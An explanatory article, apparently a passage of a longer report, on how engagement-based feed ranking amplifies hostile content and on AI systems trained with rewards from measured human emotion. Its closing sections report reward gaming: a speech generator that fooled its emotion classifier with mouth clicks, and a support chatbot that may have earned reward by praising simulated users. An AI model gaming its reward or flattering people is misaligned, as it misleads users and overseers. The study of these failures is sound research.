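To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues recorded which posts participants liked, reposted and replied to during the following 24 hours. The table shows how closely the values in those posts matched the participants' own.

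| Values in posts that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| participants liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| participants reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| participants replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| X's ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People liked and reposted things that agreed with their values, but the posts they replied to showed no such pattern. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and the system then shows them more such posts. The loop would be weaker for Republicans because the posts they reply to clash less with their values.

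Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, so the argument depends on X giving them unusual influence. The 2023 weights suggest that this is possible. If the other 93.2% were all likes, and X's predictions matched how often people took each action, replies would contribute 0.068 × 13.5 = 0.92 to the total score and likes would contribute 0.47, so replies would account for about two-thirds of the total. With the ordinary August 2026 weight, they would account for about 42%. Replies can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the feed, even though the prediction model doesn't necessarily learn more from one reply than from one like.

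Epstein and colleagues say that X weights predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes. That is the ratio of the 2023 weights, 13.5 to 0.5, but they collected their feeds in autumn 2024, for which no weights are public. The behavioural evidence is also thin, since only 149 participants supplied the 961 interactions that the researchers could analyse, and about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies.

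The study was observational, so more replies would not establish the cause. X's ranking might promote certain values for everyone, whatever each person replies to. It amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. If most participants rated caring highly, this tilt could produce a negative correlation without any individual feedback loop. Likes, reposts and replies across the platform also went to posts whose values were closer to those of Republicans, which is another possible explanation for the gap between the parties. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

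The study also measured values, not anger. A user who ranks tradition low might reply to a post about a village festival out of curiosity. Some accounts of the research go further than its data. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but in the paper this isn't true of likes or reposts, which were the great majority of interactions. Epstein and colleagues call for causal tests of their explanation. One test would change the reply weight for a random group of users and compare their feeds with everyone else's.

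### X's change to the reply predictor

X had already changed how it weighted replies when the study appeared on 17 August 2026. The next day, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the study's account was out of date. "The largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor," Bier wrote, as 404 Media reported. Ragebait is content that provokes anger to attract engagement. Bier added that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier said that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, and that this had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

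This is an unusually direct statement about the cause from someone who had helped run the service. But Bier gave no data and did not explain how X had identified ragebait, how much of it people had seen before the change, or whether X had compared users with and without the boost. The company did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

Bier had also described the purpose differently when he announced the change on 13 July. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he called it a "small tweak" to make posts more visible to mutuals, people who follow each other. He said the ranking had lacked information about these relationships, so users saw fewer replies from friends and the reply section felt like a battleground among strangers. His explanation included reducing hostility but didn't mention that angry replies had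 taught the feed what to show.

The published code documents the change but not its results. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the boost adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making the new weight 20, four times the old one. The boost applies only to original posts by mutuals, and it has little effect on a post that the user is unlikely to reply to.

In the earlier example, the boost would raise the garden photograph's score from 0.075 to 0.15, provided that the friend and the user follow each other. The stranger's insult would keep its score of 0.115, or 0.086 after the discount that X applies to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the photograph would now rank first. Across a whole feed, the boost could displace a lot of ragebait this way, because places near the top are limited.

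But the boost doesn't make a stranger's infuriating post less rewarding. A user with few mutuals would see little change, and a reply to anyone else still weighs ten times as much as a like. The boost can also reward provocation by friends. If the insult came from a mutual, it would score 0.415, nearly three times as much as the garden.

X has also reduced the incentive to seek replies. Bier said, according to VentureBeat, that replies no longer count toward X's payments to creators, a rule intended to discourage groups of users from replying to one another for money. This rule affects what people post, while the boost affects which posts others see, so if ragebait did fall tenfold, separating the two effects would require a controlled comparison, which X has not published. Even a controlled test of the boost might not show that the feed had stopped learning from angry replies, because showing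 more friends' posts would reduce ragebait anyway if friends post less of it than strangers do.

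## What happened when hostile content was turned down

If provocation brings a platform more feedback, people should react less when their feeds become less hostile. One test comes from Facebook's own data, because the company gave angry reactions extra weight for years and then stopped counting them. Several research teams have also hidden, moved or added hostile posts and measured what users did next.

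### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook added five reactions besides "like" in 2016. From 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), using documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen. The company was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. Reacting took slightly more effort than tapping "like", so Facebook treated it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression.

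The rule gave an angry reaction the same weight as a love reaction, so a post gained as much from infuriating people as from pleasing them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged users to choose the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, although this would make Facebook show similar posts more often.

Some employees saw the risk, and one asked whether the weighting would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab (2021). In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Employees proposed lowering the value of the reactions most common on such posts, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. It acted in 2020, after further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on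 their own posts.

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love and sad reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook had also tried to demote harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

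Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to one document, users were just as active as before. This suggests that Facebook could stop rewarding anger without losing feedback.

However, the last cut only lowered the weight of an angry reaction from 1.5 likes to zero, and Facebook changed other weights at about the same time. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week in a 2020 document, compared with 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes. If Facebook predicted reactions in these proportions, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the combined weight of the three, even when angry and love reactions each counted as five likes. Removing that weight could greatly change the ranking of posts that attracted angry reactions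 while barely affecting most of the feed, so it is not very surprising that activity held steady. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the changes in content or activity.

Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever replied that the company was still working to reduce the spread of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with disproportionately many angry reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the newspaper's framing and describes the weights as engineers' attempt to account for the stronger emotions the new reactions expressed. The two accounts are compatible because a company can promote anger without meaning to.

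### Hiding toxic posts

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American desktop users. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants, and did so for six weeks.

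A classifier estimated what share of human raters would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave a discussion. The extension hid any text for which this estimate was above 0.3. This removed about 7% of what the three sites would have shown and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People whose feeds were filtered spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (about 9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (about 7%). Their time on Twitter did not change significantly, though they opened it less often. An index combining time, reactions, posts, advertisements seen and other measures across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

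Hiding posts leaves less to read, which could lower some of these measures automatically, so the researchers also counted the posts and comments Facebook tried to show, including hidden ones. That number fell by 23%, so people were scrolling through less of the site. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Some of the attention the filtered platforms lost probably went to their competitors.

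The same researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey experiment to find out why toxicity holds attention. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, although doing so earned them nothing. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read posts like a hateful one than similar neutral posts, but profanity made no clear difference. Curiosity can evidently draw people into discussions they would pay to avoid, and training a model on clicks would count this as a success.

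The filter also reduced the average toxicity of people's own posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written. If everyone's feed were filtered, the ranking would have fewer toxic posts and comments to promote.

In a similar six-week experiment with 664 desktop users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. They suggest that people became lonelier, or saw themselves as less moral relative to others than they had before.

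### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of hostile political posts instead of hiding them. They followed 1,256 American X users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign.

A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. For three days, the extension left the order of posts unchanged. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another. The first group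 saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more than its own control group.

The detailed results below come from the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Feelings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome, compared with controls | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
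| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Like rate | 4.15% against 4.96% (not significant) | 5.46% against 4.48% (not significant) |
| Repost rate | 0.46% against 0.74% (not significant) | 1.07% against 0.52% (not significant) |

The extension measured anger and sadness with short surveys in the feed. Calm and excitement did not change, so hostile posts made people feel worse without reliably changing their overall arousal. The effects on emotion were no longer significant in a survey after the experiment, which suggests they were brief. The effect on warmth was still significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 points for the group that saw fewer hostile posts.

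Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. In the preprint, neither treatment significantly changed likes, reposts, replies, new posts, visits or time on X. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the *Science* article, reports that engagement fell slightly, with people who had less hostile feeds spending less time on X and giving fewer likes. The article's abstract includes no engagement result.

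A small loss is compatible with both accounts. Most of the differences in the preprint suggested that people are less active when they see less hostility, but the study was too small to measure these differences well. For example, the repost rate more than doubled among people who saw extra hostile posts, but the increase was not statistically significant. The preprint is therefore weak evidence that hostility brings X no extra feedback.

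In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. If this holds more widely, a feed that maximises engagement would show more hostility partly because it would favour politics, and much political content is hostile. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention met the study's definition of hostile content.

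### Changing the whole ranking

Other experiments have replaced the whole ranking. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of self-reported use of X. Moving the other way lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The algorithmic feed promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. After seven weeks, people who had switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

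Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such political effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite related experiments that limited reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of these changed polarisation either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that showing fewer like-minded posts also had no effect on time spent. Departing from a platform's usual ranking therefore does not always reduce engagement.

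On Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could write the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, who also led the research on moral-emotional words. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Americans used one of three feeds:

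- an engagement-based feed, which favoured posts that people were likely to react to
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters

On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users did not post, like or share significantly more than the others. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky less than people with the diversified feed. This is the most direct evidence that a ranking can amplify outrage without gaining much feedback. However, Bluesky's users lean left and may react differently from X's.

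Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, using a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users for up to six months. They tested five alternative rankings, while 2,729 of the 9,386 participants kept the platforms' own. Some alternatives added news or posts likely to interest both parties. The ranking that came closest to turning down hostile content promoted compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage.

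Across the five rankings, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The ranking that demoted outrage followed the same pattern. It also reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, compared with 0.027 for all five together. A similar ranking that promoted constructive posts without demoting outrage had no significant effect on polarisation, though the difference between these two rankings could be due to chance.

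### Why the results differ

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement, while Stray and colleagues conclude that better rankings need not conflict with the business model. In both studies, people spent less time on Facebook when researchers made their feeds less hostile, although the drop in Stray and colleagues' study was less than a third as large. The findings differ mainly on X, formerly Twitter, where the evidence is imprecise. In the toxicity experiment, the 95% interval for the change in time on Twitter runs from a decrease of about 2.3 minutes a day to an increase of 1.6. That range includes both a drop as large in percentage terms as Facebook's and the small increase that Stray and colleagues found.

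The experiments also differed in what replaced the hostile posts. The extension hid toxic comments and the replies to them, which removed arguments that users might have joined. Moving a hostile post down the feed makes room for another post, which may be just as interesting. A chronological feed removes all personalisation, including the selection of posts about a user's hobbies, so a fall in engagement is weak evidence about the effect of hostility.

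Similar differences help explain the political results. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all posts of one kind, chosen because it seemed likely to make people dislike the other party. The Meta experiments changed the order or sources of posts, which affected hostility only indirectly. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge consider this the most likely reason their results differ from Meta's.

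Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation: most of Meta's users had used ranked feeds for years, so turning the ranking off could not undo what they had already learned or whom they had already followed. This also fits the one-way effect on X, but it doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues could change feelings within a week among people who already used the algorithmic feed. Their experiment differed in that it removed hostile posts directly, whichever accounts posted them.

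None of these studies shows clearly whether hostility brings more replies, which carry the most weight of the common reactions in X's formula. Time spent can fall while replies rise, or the reverse, and a ranking model trained on replies would respond to the change in replies rather than to time spent.

### What short experiments miss

A browser extension changes what a few people see, but the platform's ranking model keeps learning from everyone else. The 391 people in the toxicity experiment's treatment group were fewer than one in a million of Twitter's users. Even if they had completely stopped replying to hostile posts, this would have made almost no difference to a model retrained on the whole platform's data.

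The platforms did not start offering less toxic content to the individual users for whom the extension hid toxic posts. The average toxicity of what the platforms tried to show was 0.064 in the treatment group and 0.063 in the control group. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube could not detect that the extension was hiding posts, but they could detect that these users no longer reacted to them. In principle, as a co-author of the toxicity study explains in ProMarket, the algorithms could have treated this as a loss of interest in toxic content and offered less of it. One possible reason they did not is that participants did around 40% of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on other devices, where the extension hid nothing and they could react as before.

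Retraining on everyone's changed behaviour could make the effects larger. In the earlier example of a feed that predicts anger, the share of users who get angry is a + 0.5t, where t is the model's prediction, and retraining settles with 80% angry when a is 0.4. Suppose a filter lowers a to 0.3. While the model still predicts 80%, the share falls to 70%. After retraining, the prediction falls too, and the share settles at 60%. An experiment with a few hundred users would measure only the first half of this drop. If angry people supplied more feedback, the experiment would also miss half of the feedback the platform would lose.

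Retraining could also weaken the filter's effects. If X removed hostile political posts but kept rewarding its model for replies, the model might learn to promote other posts that start arguments, such as those about celebrity feuds. X would then lose fewer replies than a short experiment suggested, and the filter would calm users less.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their extension did, partly because politicians and journalists would have less reason to write divisive posts and partly because less polarised users share less divisive material. They argue that six months was probably long enough for users to form new habits, which they say usually takes about three months. But the participants formed those habits while the ranking models and the people writing posts were still responding to everyone else.

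Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions is different because it applied across the platform, so authors could respond to it and the ranking could learn from the behaviour that followed. But such a change leaves no unaffected group for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of what followed was due to the change.

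## Machines rewarded with measured emotion

Facebook's ranking used emotional reactions as one of many signals. Researchers have also built systems whose reward is a reading of someone's emotion, taken from a face, a laugh or a game player's own record of excitement. These systems clearly have an incentive to elicit the emotion, because that is their task. It is less clear how well they succeed, and whether the readings match what people feel.

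### Rewards from faces

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, put a furry robot in three preschool classrooms, where it played a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged three to five. A smartphone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates two things from a face: valence, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. Engagement here means a facial reading, not recorded behaviour on a service. The robot's reward was:

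reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) ÷ 2 + 0.6 × engagement

An extra point of engagement therefore added 0.6 to the reward, three times as much as an extra point of valence.

After each task in the game, the robot chose one of seven responses, such as cheering, yawning or doing nothing. It learned with SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each response will bring in each situation. A situation consisted of the child's valence, the child's engagement, whether the child had just touched the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. The robot began by mirroring the child's mood. With some children it then learned from the rewards, while with others it kept its original rules.

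The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 34 children who took part, nine in each group. They left out children who attended fewer than three sessions and children still learning English, who did not follow the robot's instructions. Between the first session and the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other (p = 0.025). This is evidence that the learning made children look happier, but the sample was very small, and the groups did not differ significantly in either the first or the last session alone.

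Engagement had the larger weight in the reward, but the robot hardly affected it. Of the robot's gestures and expressions, only the yawn changed engagement significantly, lowering it while raising valence. A yawn would increase the reward only if valence rose by more than three points for each point engagement fell.

The children learned some Spanish words, but Gordon and colleagues report no comparison of learning between the two groups, so happier faces may not have meant that children learned more. *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes a later robot companion for early literacy that also learned from children's emotional cues. Park and colleagues found that children with the personalised robot learned and retained more target words than children in the other groups.

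In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things such as cats and crabs. A web app showed people the sketches while their webcams filmed their faces. A classifier scored the strength of several expressions, and the researchers compared each score with the viewer's average, because people's resting faces differ.

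In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, sketches with higher quality ratings tended to bring more contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and less concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41), which suggested what to reward. The researchers then collected the reactions of 28 people to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN represents each sketch as 128 numbers, so the researchers trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from those numbers and another to adjust the numbers until the predicted expressions improved. The training raised predicted amusement and contentment and lowered concentration and sadness.

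In a double-blind test with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the originals. Another 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, and preferred the new model's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times. The second test is more convincing because it did not rely on the facial classifier that supplied the training signal. The model learned, among other things, to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. But it learned from one fixed collection of reactions, so it never trained on the smiles its new drawings produced.

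### A robot that tells jokes

Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to shape the humor of a robot*, rewarded a robot for amusing a single listener. Face-analysis software estimated the probability of a smile from a webcam, and another classifier estimated the probability of laughter from a microphone:

reward = ½ × average smile probability + ½ × average laughter probability

The averages covered the time from the punchline to the end of the robot's action. To give laughs more weight, the researchers left readings without laughter out of the second average, so one laugh near the end could count as much as laughter throughout. They also used the classifiers' confidence to measure how intense a laugh or smile was, although a classifier may assign high confidence to a quiet chuckle.

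The robot could tell three types of joke, pull faces, make sounds or combine these. A linear model estimated the reward for each category from how much the listener was currently smiling and laughing. The robot usually chose the category with the highest estimate and tried a random one 10% of the time.

Twenty-four students each sat through two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Over both sessions, the two robots' average rewards differed by 1.2 percentage points, less than the standard error. The learning robot did better when the researchers compared first sessions only, with 12 students per robot (p = 0.02). They chose this comparison after seeing that amusement carried over from the first session to the second. The reason is sensible, but a comparison chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence.

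The students' opinions were also mixed. Just over half preferred whichever robot came second, and the students sometimes found the random robot funnier. Weber and colleagues suspect that variety helped it, since a robot that finds a kind of joke that works tends to repeat it. *Shaping a social robot's humor with Natural Language Generation* (Ritschel and André, 2018) proposes combining this kind of learning with automatic language generation, which would give a robot much more to try than a fixed list of jokes.

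### Racing games that reward arousal

The tutor, the drawing model and the joke-telling robot received more reward when people looked pleased. Two experiments with a rally-driving game rewarded arousal, whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

*Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) trained AI drivers on records from 27 expert players who had marked how aroused they felt throughout the game. Nobody's emotions changed during training, because the program estimated arousal from these records. It found the five recorded moments most similar to the current state of the game and averaged the players' arousal at those moments, giving closer matches more weight.

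One driver's reward was simply high arousal. Another driver earned more for staying close to the experts' average arousal at each point in the race:

reward = average of (1 − |estimated arousal − experts' arousal|)²

The drivers learned through Go-Blend, an algorithm that saves promising states of the game, returns to them and tries random actions from there. The table gives averages from three runs, with arousal on a scale from 0 to 1.

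| Driver rewarded for | Estimated arousal | Final score (experts scored 16) |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| Matching the experts' arousal | 0.50 | 11.0 |
| Game score | 0.39 | 12.3 |

The driver rewarded for high arousal swerved even when it was on a good course, and spent 60% of its time off the road. In the run shown in the paper, it did not finish a lap. A reward for arousal alone cannot distinguish excitement from frustration. The researchers suspect that players had marked their own mistakes as highly arousing because mistakes are frustrating, and that the driver was recreating them.

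Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, trained a program to build the racetracks instead. For each new track, an AI driver completed three laps while a similar lookup predicted every three seconds whether a player's arousal would rise or fall. The designer chose a target, such as arousal that rises throughout, and the program's reward was:

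reward = −(area between the predicted arousal curve and the target curve)

The program built tracks piece by piece, using a variant of the same search algorithm. When the target was constantly rising arousal, the arousal predicted for players in general matched it 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for randomly built tracks. The exciting tracks had more loops and bridges, which made the AI driver more likely to crash or leave the road.

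These figures measure agreement with a predictor, and one result casts doubt on its accuracy. Players the researchers call "unexcited experts" became steadily less aroused after the original race began, yet the predictor estimated that their arousal would rise about 90% of the time even on random tracks. Barthet, Branco and colleagues suggest that the AI driver, which played at roughly a beginner's level, distorted the predictions for experts. All the arousal records came from a single track, and no live players tried the new tracks.

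### A chatbot and its simulated friend

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an emotional-support chatbot with simulated users. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each chatbot reply, the model reasoned about how that person would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and the chatbot's reward was the final score divided by 100.

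The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters using PPO, a policy-gradient method. Its average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Its score in casual conversation also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, and it lost little of its ability in mathematics.

During training, the chatbot praised the simulated users more and expressed much more empathy. It rarely gave advice, but its advice began to raise the emotion score instead of lowering it. Because the score rises as the user feels better, the reward favours comfort over arousal, and soothing a user is rewarded as much as delighting one.

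Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that the chatbot became genuinely empathetic rather than gaming the reward by writing longer replies. But it could also have gamed the reward with praise, which would earn points if it pleased the simulated user, whether or not the user deserved it. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and the test, and it also identified the chatbot's strategies. The results are therefore strong evidence that the chatbot learned to please troubled users as DeepSeek-V3 simulates them, but weaker evidence that it would please real people in distress.

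### Emotion as evidence

A system can also read emotion without trying to produce any. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used facial reactions to infer how well an agent was doing its job. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay rose with the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to want it to do well. The researchers told them a camera would record their reactions, but not what the recordings were for.

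Software extracted facial movements and head motions from the videos, and a neural network learned to predict from them which of the three events had just happened. The network received no data about the game, so the researchers could apply it to other tasks. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi started with no information about which objects were valuable. It updated the probability of each possible ranking as the viewers reacted, and drove according to the most probable one. It earned more than random driving in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the ranking it favoured at the end led to the best behaviour.

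The signal in viewers' faces was faint. When six of the researchers watched the faces and tried to rank the objects, five did better than chance, but only one significantly so. Yet in a different task, in which a robot sorted recycling, a ranking of eight performances based on the pooled reactions of 14 people agreed fairly well with the true ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.70).

The taxi's goal was to do what the viewer wanted, and smiles were only clues to what that was. Suppose good and bad events are equally common, and viewers smile after 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A smile then implies a 75% chance that the event was good. Now suppose the taxi tells jokes, so that viewers smile 90% of the time after either kind of event. Joking would benefit a taxi rewarded for smiles, but it would hinder a taxi trying to learn what its viewers want, because smiles would no longer separate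 good events from bad. If the learning taxi went on using the old percentages, it would estimate a 75% chance that the event was good after each smile, when the true chance was 50%.

Provocation can also improve evidence. Sadigh and colleagues' car learned more by edging into a lane, because it took its own manoeuvre into account. Evidence suffers when a system ignores its own influence on people or makes everybody react alike.

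Treating emotion as evidence is not a complete protection either. If a developer used the network's reading of a face directly as the training reward, the system would again have an incentive to provoke the expressions that earn reward. Cui and colleagues' taxi could only drive, so it had few ways to affect faces except by doing well or badly. They warn that others could misuse the method by recording people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent to make the messages more persuasive.

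Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of evidence in the brain in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*. They used recordings from optical sensors that tracked blood-related signals from the front of the brain in 21 people as they watched or steered a simulated robot moving a cube. A classifier used these signals to estimate whether the robot's action was close to optimal. Its two-way classifications scored 0.67 to 0.72 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

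The researchers added this estimate, weighted by the classifier's confidence, to different parts of the learning algorithm. Learning clearly improved when they added it to the robot's estimates of each action's long-term value, but adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The robot could not have provoked any of these brain signals, because the researchers had recorded them beforehand. But the classifier had learned from a near-optimal program's assessment of each action, which may differ from the participants' own.

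Text can supply such evidence too. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from users' chat messages. Its rubric gives a 4 when a user builds on an answer with clear enthusiasm, and normally a 3 when the message is neutral, such as "Okay, next question." An optional check can raise that 3 to a 4 if the answer was objectively good. This reduces the model's disadvantage when a user is calm, but the top score of 5 still requires the user to express satisfaction.

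### When eliciting emotion becomes gaming

Eliciting an emotion is legitimate when people want the emotion itself and have agreed to the attempt, as when an audience comes to hear jokes. A system games its reward when designers reward an emotion because it usually accompanies something else, and the system produces only the emotion. A tutor that delighted children but taught them nothing would be doing this, and chatbots that learn from hearts or thumbs-up ratings raise similar doubts.

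Jaques and colleagues suggest that a system motivated by people's expressed satisfaction will be less likely to act against their interests. That holds only as long as the system has no easier way to produce expressions of satisfaction than by satisfying people. One way to check whether it does is to measure the intended result separately from the emotion.

| System | What its designers wanted | Separate check |
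|---|---|---|
| Robot tutor (2016) | Children who learn Spanish | Vocabulary test, but no reported comparison between groups |
| Drawing model | Better drawings | Viewers' choices between sketches, which favoured the new model |
| Joke-telling robot | An amused listener | Questionnaires, with mixed results |
| Racetrack generator | Races that feel as the designer intended | None with live players |
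| Support chatbot | Comfort for troubled people | Judgements by language models |

Designers can also limit what the system controls. Gordon and colleagues' robot chose only how to respond after each task, while a separate character on the tablet taught the Spanish words, so the robot could not have prompted more cheerful faces by dropping the difficult words.

### Errors that a learner can exploit

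Even an accurate reading of a face can mislead about the cause of a feeling. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI that draws, or at their own faces on the webcam feed. One viewer beamed at a sketch that was no better than a scribble. People also smile when they are frustrated. The meaning of an expression can also change over time, as the more sketches people had already seen, the sadder they tended to look.

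Timing adds further errors. Some of the joke-telling robot's listeners needed a moment to understand a joke and laughed only after the next action had begun, so the robot could credit the laugh to the wrong action. The classifiers also make mistakes. The laughter detector was right about 84% of the time on recordings of people it had not heard in training.

Random errors mostly slow learning down. When Santaniello and colleagues added random errors to their classifier's output, the robot's gains shrank toward what it achieved without brain signals. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a learner can find and repeat them. If some grimace made listeners screw up their faces in a way the software always classified as a smile, a robot rewarded for smiles would learn to make that grimace. No such behavior was reported in the face-reading experiments, but their training was brief, with 25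 actions per session for the joke-telling robot and a single batch of reactions for the drawing model.

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a speech generator to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful, rewarding it when a classifier recognised the right emotion in its speech. The classifier judged the machine's own voice, not a listener's feelings. The training method passed the classifier's gradients directly to the generator, so it could adjust the sound in the direction that raised the score. The generator exploited this by producing unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the small bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which the classifier rewarded as emotion.

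Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Speech generator | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained to imitate emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Rewarded by the original classifier | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Rewarded by the hardened classifier | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The original classifier's reward improved emotional expression, but the speech sounded slightly less natural than it did after imitation training. The 95% intervals for the two naturalness ratings overlap, so the clicks are better evidence of gaming than the ratings are. The generator had apparently learned some real expression as well as ways to game the classifier.

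To make the classifier more robust, the researchers trained it further on 10,000 recordings that people had labelled by emotion. They discouraged overconfident answers, blended recordings so that its judgements changed more gradually between emotions, and trained it to resist small distortions chosen to fool it. Its accuracy on a separate Mandarin test rose from 64.4% to 81.7%, and the generator trained with its rewards received the highest ratings for both emotion and naturalness. The same remedy would be harder to apply to a system that reads its users' faces, because labellers can hear an emotion in a voice but would have to ask users what they had felt.

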